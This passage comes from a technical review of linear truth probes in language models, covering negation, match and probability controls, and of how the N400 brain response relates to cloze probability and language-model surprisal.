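| 56 | .82 | .37 | .57 |
| 60 | .83 | .41 | .53 |

An accuracy of .37 is more informative than .5, which is about what a probe that had found nothing useful would get. A probe that detected only whether the two parts of a statement match, as "the earth" and "orbit the sun" do, would get about .18 of the negated facts right if it detected match equally well with and without "not". A probe that detected truth would get about .82. The actual accuracies lie between these, which suggests that match strongly influenced the probes but was not all they had learned. A general shift in the scores of negated statements could also have moved the accuracy towards .5, because these probes use a fixed cut-off.

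Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. They expected more examples of negation to help but doubted that such additions would solve the general problem. Their results leave it unclear whether the model has no general signal of truth or has one that training on affirmative statements fails to isolate.

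### Separating truth from match

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argued that the general signal exists. In models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, they found that true and false statements separate within a plane. One of its two directions, **g** here, is a general truth direction. The other, **s**, is a truth direction that reverses when the statement is negated. Let T be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let P be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A statement's activation vector is then roughly

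**a** = **c** + T**g** + TP**s**

where **c** is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity. TP is match, so **s** is the match direction and the arithmetic of the four-cell design applies. True and false statements differ along **g** + **s** if they are affirmative and along **g** − **s** if they are negated, which is why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones.

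The same formulas can be used to recover the two directions. If **d**₊ is the truth direction found in affirmative statements and **d**₋ the one found in negated statements, then **g** is proportional to **d**₊ + **d**₋ and **s** to **d**₊ − **d**₋. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a follow-up on small language models, uses formulas of this kind.

Calling **s** a kind of truth direction is a little misleading, because an association between "robin" and "bird" would be enough to produce it, without any assessment of whether the statement is true.

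A small example shows why the relative sizes of **g** and **s** matter. Suppose they are perpendicular and a probe trained on affirmative statements has learned **g** + **s**. The table gives the probe's scores (leaving out **c**) when match shifts the activations twice as far as truth does, and when truth shifts them twice as far as match does.

| Statement | **g** has length 1, **s** has length 2 | **g** has length 2, **s** has length 1 |
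|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 5 | 5 |
| False affirmative | −5 | −5 |
| True negated | −3 | 3 |
| False negated | 3 | −3 |

The probe performs equally well on affirmative statements in both cases, but its AUROC on negated statements is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If **g** and **s** had the same length, the probe would give true and false negated statements the same score, and its AUROC on them would be 0.5.

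Bürger and colleagues trained their probe on both affirmative and negated statements so that it could use **g** alone. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the AI Alignment Forum, the probe classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. It also detected lies with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression, in 52 scenarios where the model itself produced the falsehood.

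Balancing affirmative and negated statements cancels match, but not every other feature that might accompany truth. A commenter on the forum asked whether the general direction might combine several simpler features. One of the paper's authors replied that they could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change of material. The direction had, however, held up on new topics, new types of statement and the lie scenarios.

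### Differences between models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed because LLaMA-30B did not represent truth consistently. If so, the same probes should do better on more capable models.

Researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. For Llama-2-7B, the probes did not generalise to negation on any of the six topics. They generalised on four topics each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of probe made little difference.

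Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for affirmative statements about animals then had an AUROC between .50 and .58, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. The probes therefore could not have created the signal on their own, but this result does not show whether they detected truth or match.

The counts of successful topics don't show how well each probe separated true statements from false ones. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that ordered 55 per cent of the true-false pairs correctly would pass. Probes with AUROCs of 0.45 and 0 would both fail, although the first is close to guessing and the second separates the statements perfectly but in the wrong order.

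*The Geometry of Truth* had also looked at how probes depend on scale. A LessWrong post, *How well do truth probes generalise*, discusses the hypothesis that small models represent surface features of the text, mid-sized ones represent something like the "close association" between Beijing and China, and large ones may represent truth. This hypothesis would fit the new results. If it is right, probes on mid-sized models would be the ones that fail when "not" appears.

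Bao and colleagues tested only one layer in each model, the one that most clearly separated true and false statements (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). When truth and match change in strength from layer to layer, a single layer can misrepresent the whole model.

### From match to truth across layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Each probe's input was the layer's activations at the statement's final full stop. They tested the probes on new affirmative statements and on 478 negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

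From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false new affirmative statements almost perfectly, so they would have looked like excellent truth probes in a test that used only such statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements also classified negated ones well.

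Probes trained on negated statements were almost perfect in the early to middle layers. The activations there distinguish "Paris is not in Australia" from "Paris is not in France", but a probe trained on affirmative statements labels the first false and the second true.

To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lay along each of Bürger's two directions.

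| Layer | General truth direction (**g**) | Match direction (**s**) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about .10 | about .38 |
| 12 | about .33 | about .33 |
| 16 | larger than **s** | falling |

If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of **g** and **s**, then **s** was about twice as long as **g** at layer 7. This matches the first case of the invented example, where the AUROC on negated statements was 0. At layer 12 the two would be about equally long, and a probe trained on affirmative statements should do little better than chance on negated ones.

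Bürger and colleagues had also analysed layer 12 in this family of models. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Bao's result for Llama-3.1-8B, where probes generalised on four of six topics, may likewise reflect a layer where neither truth nor match clearly dominates. The transition could come slightly earlier for some topics than others.

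Polarity alone can't explain the reversal, although Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly the polarity of the sentence. Every statement in the negated test set contains "not", so a probe that detected only that word would give them all similar scores and have an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that differs between true and false negated statements. One such feature is whether the city and country match. Another is predictability, since "France" is more expected than "Australia" after "The city of Paris is not in". City statements can't show which of the two the early layers track.

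The layer results also make it less clear that capability explains generalisation. Poulis and colleagues report strong generalisation between affirmative and negated city statements in all four models they tested, including a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Bao's probes failed for every topic on Llama-2-7B, which is more than three times as large. Gemma 2 is newer, so differences in training may explain this, but layer depth may also matter because Poulis and colleagues looked at deeper layers than Bao did.

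Probing a deeper layer does not always solve the problem with negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30B, all close to the end, and found accuracies below .5. Their model was older, their probes were not linear and their statements were more varied than a list of cities and countries. They also measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, whereas AUROC does not change if the scores of all negated statements shift equally. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and only a layer-by-layer comparison on the same model and statements would settle it.

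### Layer depth and reading time

The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B produce a pattern much like Fischler's. Probes on these layers score statements that pair "Paris" with "France" above statements that pair "Paris" with "Australia", whether or not the statements contain "not". In later layers, the order depends on whether the statements are true. This change across layers resembles the two-step account, and Lüdtke's experiment with pictures found a similar change between 250 and 1,500 ms.

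But a layer is a step in the computation for one token, not a moment in the reading of a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann explain that the activations at a given token and layer depend on the previous layer's activations at that token and the tokens before it. Layer 7 at the full stop can therefore use the output of layer 6 at "not" but can't use the output of layer 20, even if the model processed "not" through all 32 layers before it received the next word.

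Human readers are not known to have this restriction. They can use everything they have worked out about "not" so far when they process the next word. Dudschig and colleagues relied on this when they moved the negation to the start of the sentence to give readers more time. In a model, moving "not" earlier adds tokens between it and the full stop, but the full stop still passes through only six layers before the seventh. The number of layers is also the same for every sentence, whereas people in Fischler's experiment took longer to judge true negated sentences than false ones.

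The two measurements also differ. The N400 is a response to the critical word and involves no trained probe. Poulis and colleagues measured activations at the full stop, one token after the country's name, along a direction they chose using affirmative statements. The reversal depends on that choice, because a probe trained on negated statements at the same layer classifies them correctly. ERP researchers record voltages at the scalp, so they can't search thousands of internal values for another direction. An N400 unaffected by negation therefore doesn't show that no other brain activity distinguishes true statements from false ones.

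Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but not the reverse, so the model might compute truth in the middle layers by combining match with polarity. The variance shares are compatible with this but don't establish it, since the two signals could also develop separately. The kind of activation patching that Yoon and colleagues used could test the idea. If removing the match signal at layer 7 also removed the truth signal at layer 16, the model would probably be using match to compute truth.

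Licensed negation, where the context gives a reason for the denial, would help to identify the early signal. "The city of Paris is not in Australia", like "A robin is not a tree", denies something that nobody is likely to have supposed. If the context made the true ending the expected one, as Staab's story did for "So he didn't buy the cookies", the true ending would be more predictable but the false ending would be the better match. A probe trained on plain affirmative statements would then rank the false ending higher if it tracked match, and the true ending higher if it tracked predictability.

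## Cloze probability and the N400

To tell whether a signal tracks match or predictability, researchers have to measure how predictable each critical word is. Kutas and Hillyard discovered the N400 with nonsensical sentences like the one about warm bread and socks, so the response might have been a sign that the brain had detected an error. In 1984 they recorded responses to the last words of sentences that made sense and varied how expected those words were. The N400 grew as cloze probability fell, even though the sentences contained no errors.

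Researchers can use a cloze test to adjust the context until the critical word is as expected as they want it to be. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give an example from a reading experiment by Brothers and Kuperberg in which "glasses" followed three different beginnings:

- "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear"
- "She looks very different when she has to wear"
- "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear"

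Across 216 such sets, with about 90 answers per fragment, people supplied the critical word about 91, 20 and 1 per cent of the time. All three sentences make sense and none is truer than the others, so a difference in how people process "glasses" can't be due to nonsense or falsehood.

Cloze probability correlates strongly with the N400. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) note in *Strong Prediction* that researchers have reported correlations of −.9 or stronger. Correlations this strong depend on averaging, because responses to single words are very noisy. In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, Nieuwland and colleagues measured the effect on single trials from 334 participants at nine British laboratories. They found that the voltage at a noun became 2.22 microvolts less negative as cloze probability went from 0 to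 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69).

### Expectation and association

An expected word is usually also related in meaning to the words before it, so Kutas and Hillyard compared unexpected words that differed in how closely they were related to the expected one. After "He liked lemon and sugar in his", most people expect "tea". "Coffee" and "dog" are both unexpected, but "coffee" produced a smaller N400. Cloze probability can't explain this difference, and it does not seem to have arisen because readers expected "coffee".

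"Coffee" also makes a more sensible sentence than "dog", which could have contributed to its advantage. But Michaelov and colleagues report that many later experiments found the same advantage for related words, including some where the related word made no sense in the sentence.

Association with an earlier word in the sentence has a weaker effect on the N400 than fit with the whole sentence. Coulson and colleagues first showed people pairs of words, and "aluminum" produced a much smaller N400 after "tin" than an unrelated word did. They then put the pairs into sentences. The context supports "aluminum" in "Coke cans used to be made out of tin but now they use", but not in a sentence about throwing a tin can down the garbage disposal. "Tin" still made "aluminum" slightly easier to process in the second sentence, but fit with the whole sentence mattered far more. These results suggest that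 the N400 in Fischler's experiment followed the link between "sparrow" and "bird" because "A sparrow is not a" offers little other context, rather than because the N400 always follows links between words.

The N400 seems to depend on how much the context has prepared the reader for the word that appears, and not on how badly that word violates an expectation. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" leads readers to expect "month" instead of "hour", while "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key" creates no strong expectation. Yet "hour" and "key" produce N400s of similar size.

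### Few, most and none

Researchers can also reverse the truth of a sentence without changing the critical word by switching quantifiers, such as "most" and "few". A negative quantifier, such as "few" or "no", acts much like "not", so the four-cell design applies with the quantifier in place of polarity.

In 1992, Kounios and Holcomb used sentences such as "All rubies are gems" and "No rubies are spruces" and obtained a result like Fischler's. The quantifier did not affect the N400, although participants judged the sentences correctly afterwards. Freunberger and Nieuwland (2016), in *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences*, point out that this fits both a response to word association and the two-step account.

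In 2010, Urbach and Kutas had people read sentences that began with "Almost all groupies follow" or "Almost no groupies follow" and continued with "singers" or "boys". "Singers" produced a smaller N400 after "almost all" than after "almost no", so readers had taken some account of the quantifier. "Boys" produced the same N400 after both. People who rated the sentences found "boys" more plausible than "singers" after "almost no", but the N400 to "boys" was no smaller than the N400 to "singers". Urbach and Kutas concluded that readers use a negative quantifier immediately but only partly.

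The quantifier changes how predictable "singers" is more than how predictable "boys" is. "Almost all groupies follow" makes "singers" a reasonable guess, and "almost no" makes it a worse one. But "almost no groupies follow" leaves nearly everything else as a possible ending, so "boys" remains a poor guess even though it is plausible. In 2015, Urbach, DeLong and Kutas added a sentence of context, such as "Alex was an unusual toddler" before a sentence about what few or most children prefer. Implausible endings then produced the larger N400 after both kinds of quantifier, but only when participants did not have to judge plausibility.

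Nieuwland (2016) argued in *Quantification, prediction, and the online impact of sentence truth-value* that earlier experiments had not separated a quantifier's meaning from its effect on expectations. Participants read sentences such as "Most/Few gardeners plant their flowers during the spring/winter for best results". The "most" and "few" sentences had matching cloze probabilities, so the "few" sentences were no harder to predict.

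On average, true words produced a smaller N400 than false ones after positive quantifiers but not after negative ones, whether or not participants had to judge the sentences. In items with low cloze values, truth likewise reduced the N400 only after positive quantifiers, but as cloze values rose, the truth effects for positive and negative sentences became more alike. Nieuwland concluded that a quantifier fully affects the N400 only when readers can build it into a strong enough prediction.

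Nieuwland matched the cloze probability of true words across positive and negative sentences, but did not match true words with false ones. If "spring" has a cloze probability of .5 after "most gardeners", "winter" must have one of .5 or less, and probably much less. Predictability alone would therefore produce a smaller N400 for the true word. The experiment shows that the N400 difference between true and false words is the same in positive and negative sentences when the true words are equally predictable, but it does not show that truth has an effect separate from predictability.

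The low-cloze items come closer to such a test because their true words were nearly as unpredictable as their false ones. If the N400 measured truth directly, false words should have produced a larger response after both kinds of quantifier. They did so only after positive quantifiers, where the true words were also the matching ones.

### The same sentences spoken aloud

Freunberger and Nieuwland repeated the experiment with recordings of the 124 sets of sentences and found a different pattern. A typical item was "Practically all postmen prefer delivering mail when the weather is good", with "practically no" and "bad" in the other versions. A speaker recorded only the true sentences, and the researchers made the false ones by swapping the beginnings of the true ones, so the critical word sounded the same in both and the speaker's intonation could not reveal which sentences were false.

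Thirty people listened to each sentence and then rated their agreement with it. The researchers analysed data from 27 of them and kept only the trials on which the rating matched the intended truth value. The table gives the mean voltages at the critical word, in microvolts.

| Quantifier | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.47 | −0.99 | 0.52 |
| Negative | 0.01 | −0.96 | 0.97 |

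False words produced a larger N400 than true ones after both kinds of quantifier, and this time the pattern did not detectably depend on cloze probability. Truth (*t* = 2.14) and cloze probability (*t* = 2.83) each had a significant effect in the same statistical model, with the threshold for significance set at *t* = 2.

Freunberger and Nieuwland based each item's cloze value on its true versions only. Their statistical model could therefore compare predictable items with unpredictable ones, but it could not account for how much more predictable "good" was than "bad" within an item. The effect labelled "truth" includes that difference, so it can't show that truth matters when predictability is held constant. If the slope from the British laboratories applied to speech, a gap of about .23 in cloze probability between true and false words would produce a difference of 0.52 microvolts, and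 a gap of .44 would produce 0.97.

The advantage for true words was not detectably greater in high-cloze items than in low-cloze ones. This fits less well with an explanation based only on cloze probability, because the advantage should have been greater in high-cloze items if it arose simply because people could predict the true words. With 27 listeners, however, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference, and a context that strongly suggests "good" may also make its opposite easier to process, as with "tea" and "coffee". Freunberger and Nieuwland think that the rhythm and intonation of speech helped listeners form predictions even in low-cloze sentences. If so, the cloze values understate what the listeners expected.

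They doubt that speech would help with every negative sentence. A listener who hears "Almost no lifeguards protect" still cannot guess the next word. In a pilot experiment reported in *Quantified Sentences as a Window into Prediction and Priming*, De Santo, Rawski and colleagues had people judge sentences about coloured shapes, such as "None of the squares are red". After "all", "most" and "some", the N400 was larger for words that made the sentence false, but after "none" it was larger for words that made it true. Any colour missing from the picture makes a "none" sentence true, and usually several are missing, so the true word is hard to predict.

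Methods that do not depend on the N400 have also produced evidence against the two-step account. In *Testing two step models of negative quantification* (2024), participants saw coloured shapes and then read sentences such as "Fewer than half of the dots are blue". The researchers used machine learning to estimate from the EEG how many processing stages each sentence required. They found no evidence that "fewer than half" needed an extra stage and favour an account based on expectation.

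### Language models as a measure of expectation

A cloze test is coarse for unlikely words, and it also collects only one answer from each participant, even when other words seemed almost as likely. *So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) tested whether language models could predict the N400 better than cloze probability does.

They converted the models' probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits:

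*S*(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | context)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits.

The brain data came from the nine British laboratories. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen removed every noun with a cloze probability of 0, since models would have had an obvious advantage there. This left 15,551 trials from 94 sentences. The researchers gave eight language models the same truncated sentences that people had completed in the cloze test. They then compared how closely each model's surprisal and the equivalent measure from cloze probability fitted the size of the N400.

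The comparison used Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which is lower when a statistical model fits the data better. Researchers usually treat a difference of 4 or more as meaningful. The table covers the four language models that had a lower AIC than cloze surprisal. Its last two columns show whether adding each measure to the other significantly improved the fit.

| Language model | AIC compared with cloze | Model improves on cloze alone | Cloze improves on model alone |
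|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −11.4 | Yes | No |
| RoBERTa | −8.4 | Yes | No |
| ALBERT | −6.5 | Yes | No |
| BERT | −1.3 | Yes | Yes |

The difference for GPT-3 means that the data support its surprisal about 300 times as strongly as cloze surprisal. Answers from about 30 people still predicted the N400 better than the other four models did, including GPT-2. The models that predicted it best generally also performed best on ordinary language tasks. The test ranks the two measures of expectation but doesn't show how much of the N400 either one explains, and 94 sentences are a fairly small sample of English.

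Nair and Oh investigated why models have this advantage, using reading times instead of the N400. GPT-2 surprisal predicted reading times better than cloze surprisal on four of six measures, and adding cloze surprisal did not then significantly improve the predictions. They altered GPT-2's probabilities to remove one possible advantage at a time. In one test, they sampled only as many words from GPT-2 as people had given answers, which made its probabilities as coarse as cloze values. Their results support the explanations that models give finer probabilities, distinguish between words with similar meanings and give better estimates for rare words.

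They warn against replacing the cloze test just because models fit the data better. A language model has learned from far more text than any person has read and has perfect access to the earlier words, so it may make distinctions that human readers do not. Different measures of predictability can also lead to different conclusions.

The finer probabilities matter for any experiment on truth that matches words at a cloze probability of 0. In one set of sentences by Ito and colleagues, Jack studied medicine at university and now works as a "doctor", a "patient" or a "tenant". Nobody completed the sentence with "patient" or "tenant", and raters found the two equally implausible, yet "patient" produced a smaller N400. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen note that probabilities from even two older language models could predict this difference. If one of the two words had made the sentence true, a researcher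 relying on cloze values might have mistaken the difference for an effect of truth.

The shape of the relation between probability and the N400 makes the problem worse. Michaelov and Bergen compared several mathematical forms across 37 language models and six sets of brain data. The best single predictor overall was surprisal raised to a power below 1. To see what this means, suppose the power were one half:

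| Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Square root of surprisal | Expected answers from 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 2 | about 2 |
| 1/512 | 9 | 3 | about 0 |
| 1/65,536 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The N400 would grow by the same amount at each step, but a cloze test could not detect the last step. Two words with a cloze probability of 0 can therefore produce quite different N400s only because one is more predictable than the other.

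### Plausibility after accounting for surprisal

*Strong Prediction* comes closer to addressing truth because it includes plausibility ratings. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues recorded EEG from 50 people who read 125 sentence beginnings with four kinds of ending. The average plausibility ratings use a scale from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible).

| Ending of "It's hard to admit when one is" | Type | Mean cloze probability | Mean plausibility rating |
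|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | Most expected | .498 | 1.4 |
| incorrect | Related to the expected word | .023 | 1.5 |
| lonely | Unrelated | .023 | 1.5 |
| screened | Implausible | 0 | 4.3 |

The implausible endings produced the largest N400, and the most expected endings produced the smallest. Of the single measures, GPT-3 surprisal predicted the N400 best, followed by plausibility and then, much further behind, cloze probability.

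Plausibility still helped to predict the N400 after the researchers accounted for cloze probability and the word's similarity to its context, but it added nothing significant after they accounted for GPT-3 surprisal (χ² = 1.9, *p* = .715). They concluded that apparent effects of plausibility might be effects of predictability that cloze values are too coarse to capture. An experiment that finds an effect of truth after controlling only for cloze probability is open to the same objection.

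Despite this result, people's knowledge of what is true or plausible may influence the N400. GPT-3 surprisal and the plausibility ratings correlated at .85, so they share about 72 per cent of their variance, and a statistical model can't be used to determine which of them caused a shared effect. GPT-3 learned from text that describes the world, so its probabilities contain much information about what is true. Most of the implausible endings, such as "screened", also made little sense, so sentences that make sense but are false would be a more direct test.

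"Incorrect" and similar words produced nearly the same N400 as the most expected words, although their average cloze probability was much lower (.023 against .498). GPT-3 surprisal predicted a larger N400 difference than the researchers observed. Adding a measure of similarity to the expected word improved the fit slightly, but the improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

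### Prediction, retrieval or integration

Researchers agree that expected words produce a smaller N400 but disagree about why. On the retrieval account, the N400 reflects the effort of activating what a reader knows about a word, and less effort is needed if the context has already activated some of that knowledge. On the integration account, it reflects the effort of combining the word's meaning with the meaning of the sentence so far. Prediction is one way the context could activate knowledge in advance, so it is compatible with the retrieval account, and Michaelov and colleagues combine prediction with retrieval in *Strong Prediction*. They add that words that are easy to integrate are likely to be easy to predict too, which makes the accounts hard to separate.

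Some researchers have doubted that people predict words at all, because a sentence can continue in so many ways that most guesses would be wrong. One test is to look for an effect before the predicted word arrives. If a reader expects "kite", the article "an" should be a surprise, even though "a" and "an" mean the same and should be equally easy to integrate. DeLong and colleagues had reported this effect, and the nine British laboratories tried to reproduce it. Going from a cloze probability of 0 to 1 changed the voltage at the article by only 0.29 microvolts, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.67, although the effect at the noun was large. The result weakens the case that readers predict a word's first sound, but it doesn't show that they predict nothing. They may still predict the word's meaning, and "an" doesn't rule out "kite", since the phrase could be "an old kite".

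The N400 may also combine several processes. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* describes an experiment that separated words readers had predicted from words they had not. The effect of a successful prediction peaked at about 380 ms, and the effect of a supportive context on unpredicted words peaked at about 480 ms. About 100 ms after the prediction effect began, the response varied with how plausible the whole passage was and how similar the word was to another likely ending. Averaging the voltage from 300 to 500 ms would combine the prediction and context effects into one number.

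These accounts differ in how truth could influence the N400. If the N400 reflects retrieval, truth can affect it only through what the context has already activated. If it partly reflects integration, a word might be harder to process because the resulting sentence conflicts with what the reader knows. Neither account requires the brain to have judged the sentence true or false by 400 ms.

Some sentences that are plainly wrong produce no larger N400 than sensible ones. In a sentence about what someone eats for breakfast, the N400 to "eat" is similar whether the eaters are boys or eggs. The N400 to "menu" is also similar whether John has just entered the restaurant or just left it. Eggs, breakfast and eating are related, much as "sparrow" and "bird" are, and this seems to be enough to keep the N400 small even when the sentence is wrong.

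*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) proposes an explanation that divides a word's surprisal into the part that arises from a shallow interpretation of the sentence and the part that appears only on a deeper one. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in data from all three experiments, and deep surprisal predicted the P600, a later positive deflection, in two of them. On this account, the idea of eggs eating breakfast fits a shallow interpretation well enough, so the difficulty appears in the brain response only after the N400. A small N400 therefore does not show that a reader found the sentence true or even sensible.

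## Text probability as a control in probing studies

Psychologists use language models to estimate what human readers expect. Probing researchers can measure expectation more directly because the model they study assigns a probability to every statement they give it. They can use these probabilities to check whether a truth probe merely detects probable text.

### A probe trained on probability

Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on probability instead of truth. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens without a prompt. Each text ended with either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. The probability of the last token is unrelated to whether the text is true.

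If truth probes only detect probability, a probe trained to separate likely from unlikely endings should classify true and false statements about as well as truth probes do. This comparison is useful because the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is positive in some sets of test statements and negative in others.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
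|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | .85 |
| "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" | .95 |
| "The city of [city] is not in [country]" | −.63 |
| "The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'" | −.89 |

The probability probes were accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements. On some other sets they did worse than chance, especially where true statements were less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent information about truth that goes beyond the plausibility of the text.

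Some truth probes fail on negated statements, as a probability probe does, so the probability probe's failure does not by itself show that other probes track truth. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative city statements labelled only 37 per cent of the negated ones correctly. Stronger evidence comes from probes trained on city statements both with and without "not". They labelled 96 per cent of the negated Spanish statements correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. A probe that favoured probable text would have got most of these wrong.

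A linear probe also can't produce this result by combining probability with the presence of "not". Let M be +1 if the ending is the probable one and −1 if it is not, and let P be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the probe's score is *a*M + *b*P + *c*, and it should be positive for true statements and negative for false ones:

- true affirmative: *a* + *b* + *c* > 0
- true negated: −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0
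- false affirmative: −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0
- false negated: *a* − *b* + *c* < 0

Adding the first two lines gives *c* > 0, and adding the last two gives *c* < 0, so no choice of weights works. The model must have combined the two features, or computed truth in some other way, before the probe received the activations.

Transfer to a new topic is weaker evidence that a probe tracks truth rather than probability when the new statements are affirmative. Probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", reached .97 on the affirmative Spanish statements. In that set the true statements are also the probable ones, so a probe that had learned probability from the number comparisons could have done well too.

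A probe might also have learned which words tend to appear in true statements. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words, without a language model. They did little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets but scored .97 to .99 on the number comparisons. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. But classifiers trained on the number comparisons scored .49 on the Spanish statements, and those trained on both kinds of city statement scored .50 on the negated Spanish ones. Wording learned from the training statements therefore does not explain why the probes transferred. This control does not rule out probability as an explanation, because the classifiers have no information about how probable the language model rates each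 statement.

Other researchers have reused the texts with likely and unlikely endings to train probes at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B (*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, 2026). Probes that used "centroids", which summarize what part of a layer does to its input, transferred better to true and false statements than probes that used ordinary activations. A better detector of probability would also transfer better where true statements are the probable ones, so this result need not mean that centroids track truth more closely.

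### Moving activations along the probability direction

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions they found influence the model's true-or-false answers. They gave the model two labelled statements about Spanish words, followed by a third statement and the words "This statement is:". For the third statement they measured *D*, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

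They then changed the activations at the end of the third statement. If it was false, they added the probe's direction, and if it was true, they subtracted it. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own scores, adding it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. For false statements, the effect of the change is

effect = (*D* after the change − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

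Suppose *D* averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.38. The effect is then (0.38 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.70. An effect of 0 means that *D* did not change, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The table gives the effects of difference-in-means directions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

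| Training texts | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | .77 | .90 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | .85 | .97 |
| "Larger than" statements | .71 | .79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | .26 | .53 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | .70 | .54 |

The last row makes it harder to treat such effects as evidence of a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found the direction in that row without truth labels, yet it still moved the verdict on false statements 70 per cent of the way to "true". It did better than the direction they found with truth labels from both kinds of number comparison. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probability direction had effects of .68 and .27, against .81 and .95 for the direction from both kinds of city statement. The effects also depended heavily on the method. In the smaller model, logistic regression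 on the same likely and unlikely endings gave a direction with effects of only .05 and .08.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probability direction worked because truth and probability correlate at .95 in the Spanish statements they tested. They still list its success as an open question, since the probe classified truth poorly. Repeating the intervention on "does not mean" statements would help answer it. On these statements, adding the direction should move the model's verdict towards "FALSE" if the direction makes the two words seem to match, but towards "TRUE" if it makes the model more likely to answer "TRUE" about anything.

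### Falsehoods as probable as the truth

Researchers can choose false statements to which the model assigns about the same probability as the true ones, instead of training a separate probe on probability. Experiments with people similarly match words for cloze probability. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, applied this control to the dataset used for Azaria and Mitchell's probes. Most of the original false statements contain randomly chosen errors, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" or "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and many are very improbable as text.

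Servedio and colleagues generated new falsehoods separately for each model, in four steps:

1. They took a true statement and replaced its last part with every alternative in the dataset, for instance every other atomic number.
2. They had the model compute the perplexity of each version, and dropped the fact unless the true version was among the 10 per cent with the lowest perplexity.
3. They kept the false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
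4. They drew one of these at random, giving versions with lower perplexity a somewhat higher chance.

The second step is meant to remove facts that the model has not learned, because no probe could find knowledge that isn't there.

A false statement can be less probable than its true version by more than a factor of 1.1, because perplexity is an average per token. If both versions have *N* tokens, the false one can be up to 1.1ᴺ times less probable, which is a factor of 2.6 for ten tokens and 6.7 for twenty. There is no limit on how much more probable the false version can be, and the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones. A probe that had learned to call probable statements true should therefore have scored about .5 or less on the new set.

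Servedio and colleagues trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on all topics but one and tested each probe on the omitted topic. The table gives the accuracies at layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the probes did best on average. Only the test statements are new in the middle column, while both the training and test statements are new in the last.

| Topic | Random falsehoods | Matched falsehoods, old training set | Matched falsehoods, new training set |
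|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .92 | .89 | .93 |
| Inventions | .88 | .79 | .80 |
| Chemical elements | .70 | .68 | .66 |
| Animals | .79 | .58 | .63 |
| Companies | .87 | .78 | .83 |

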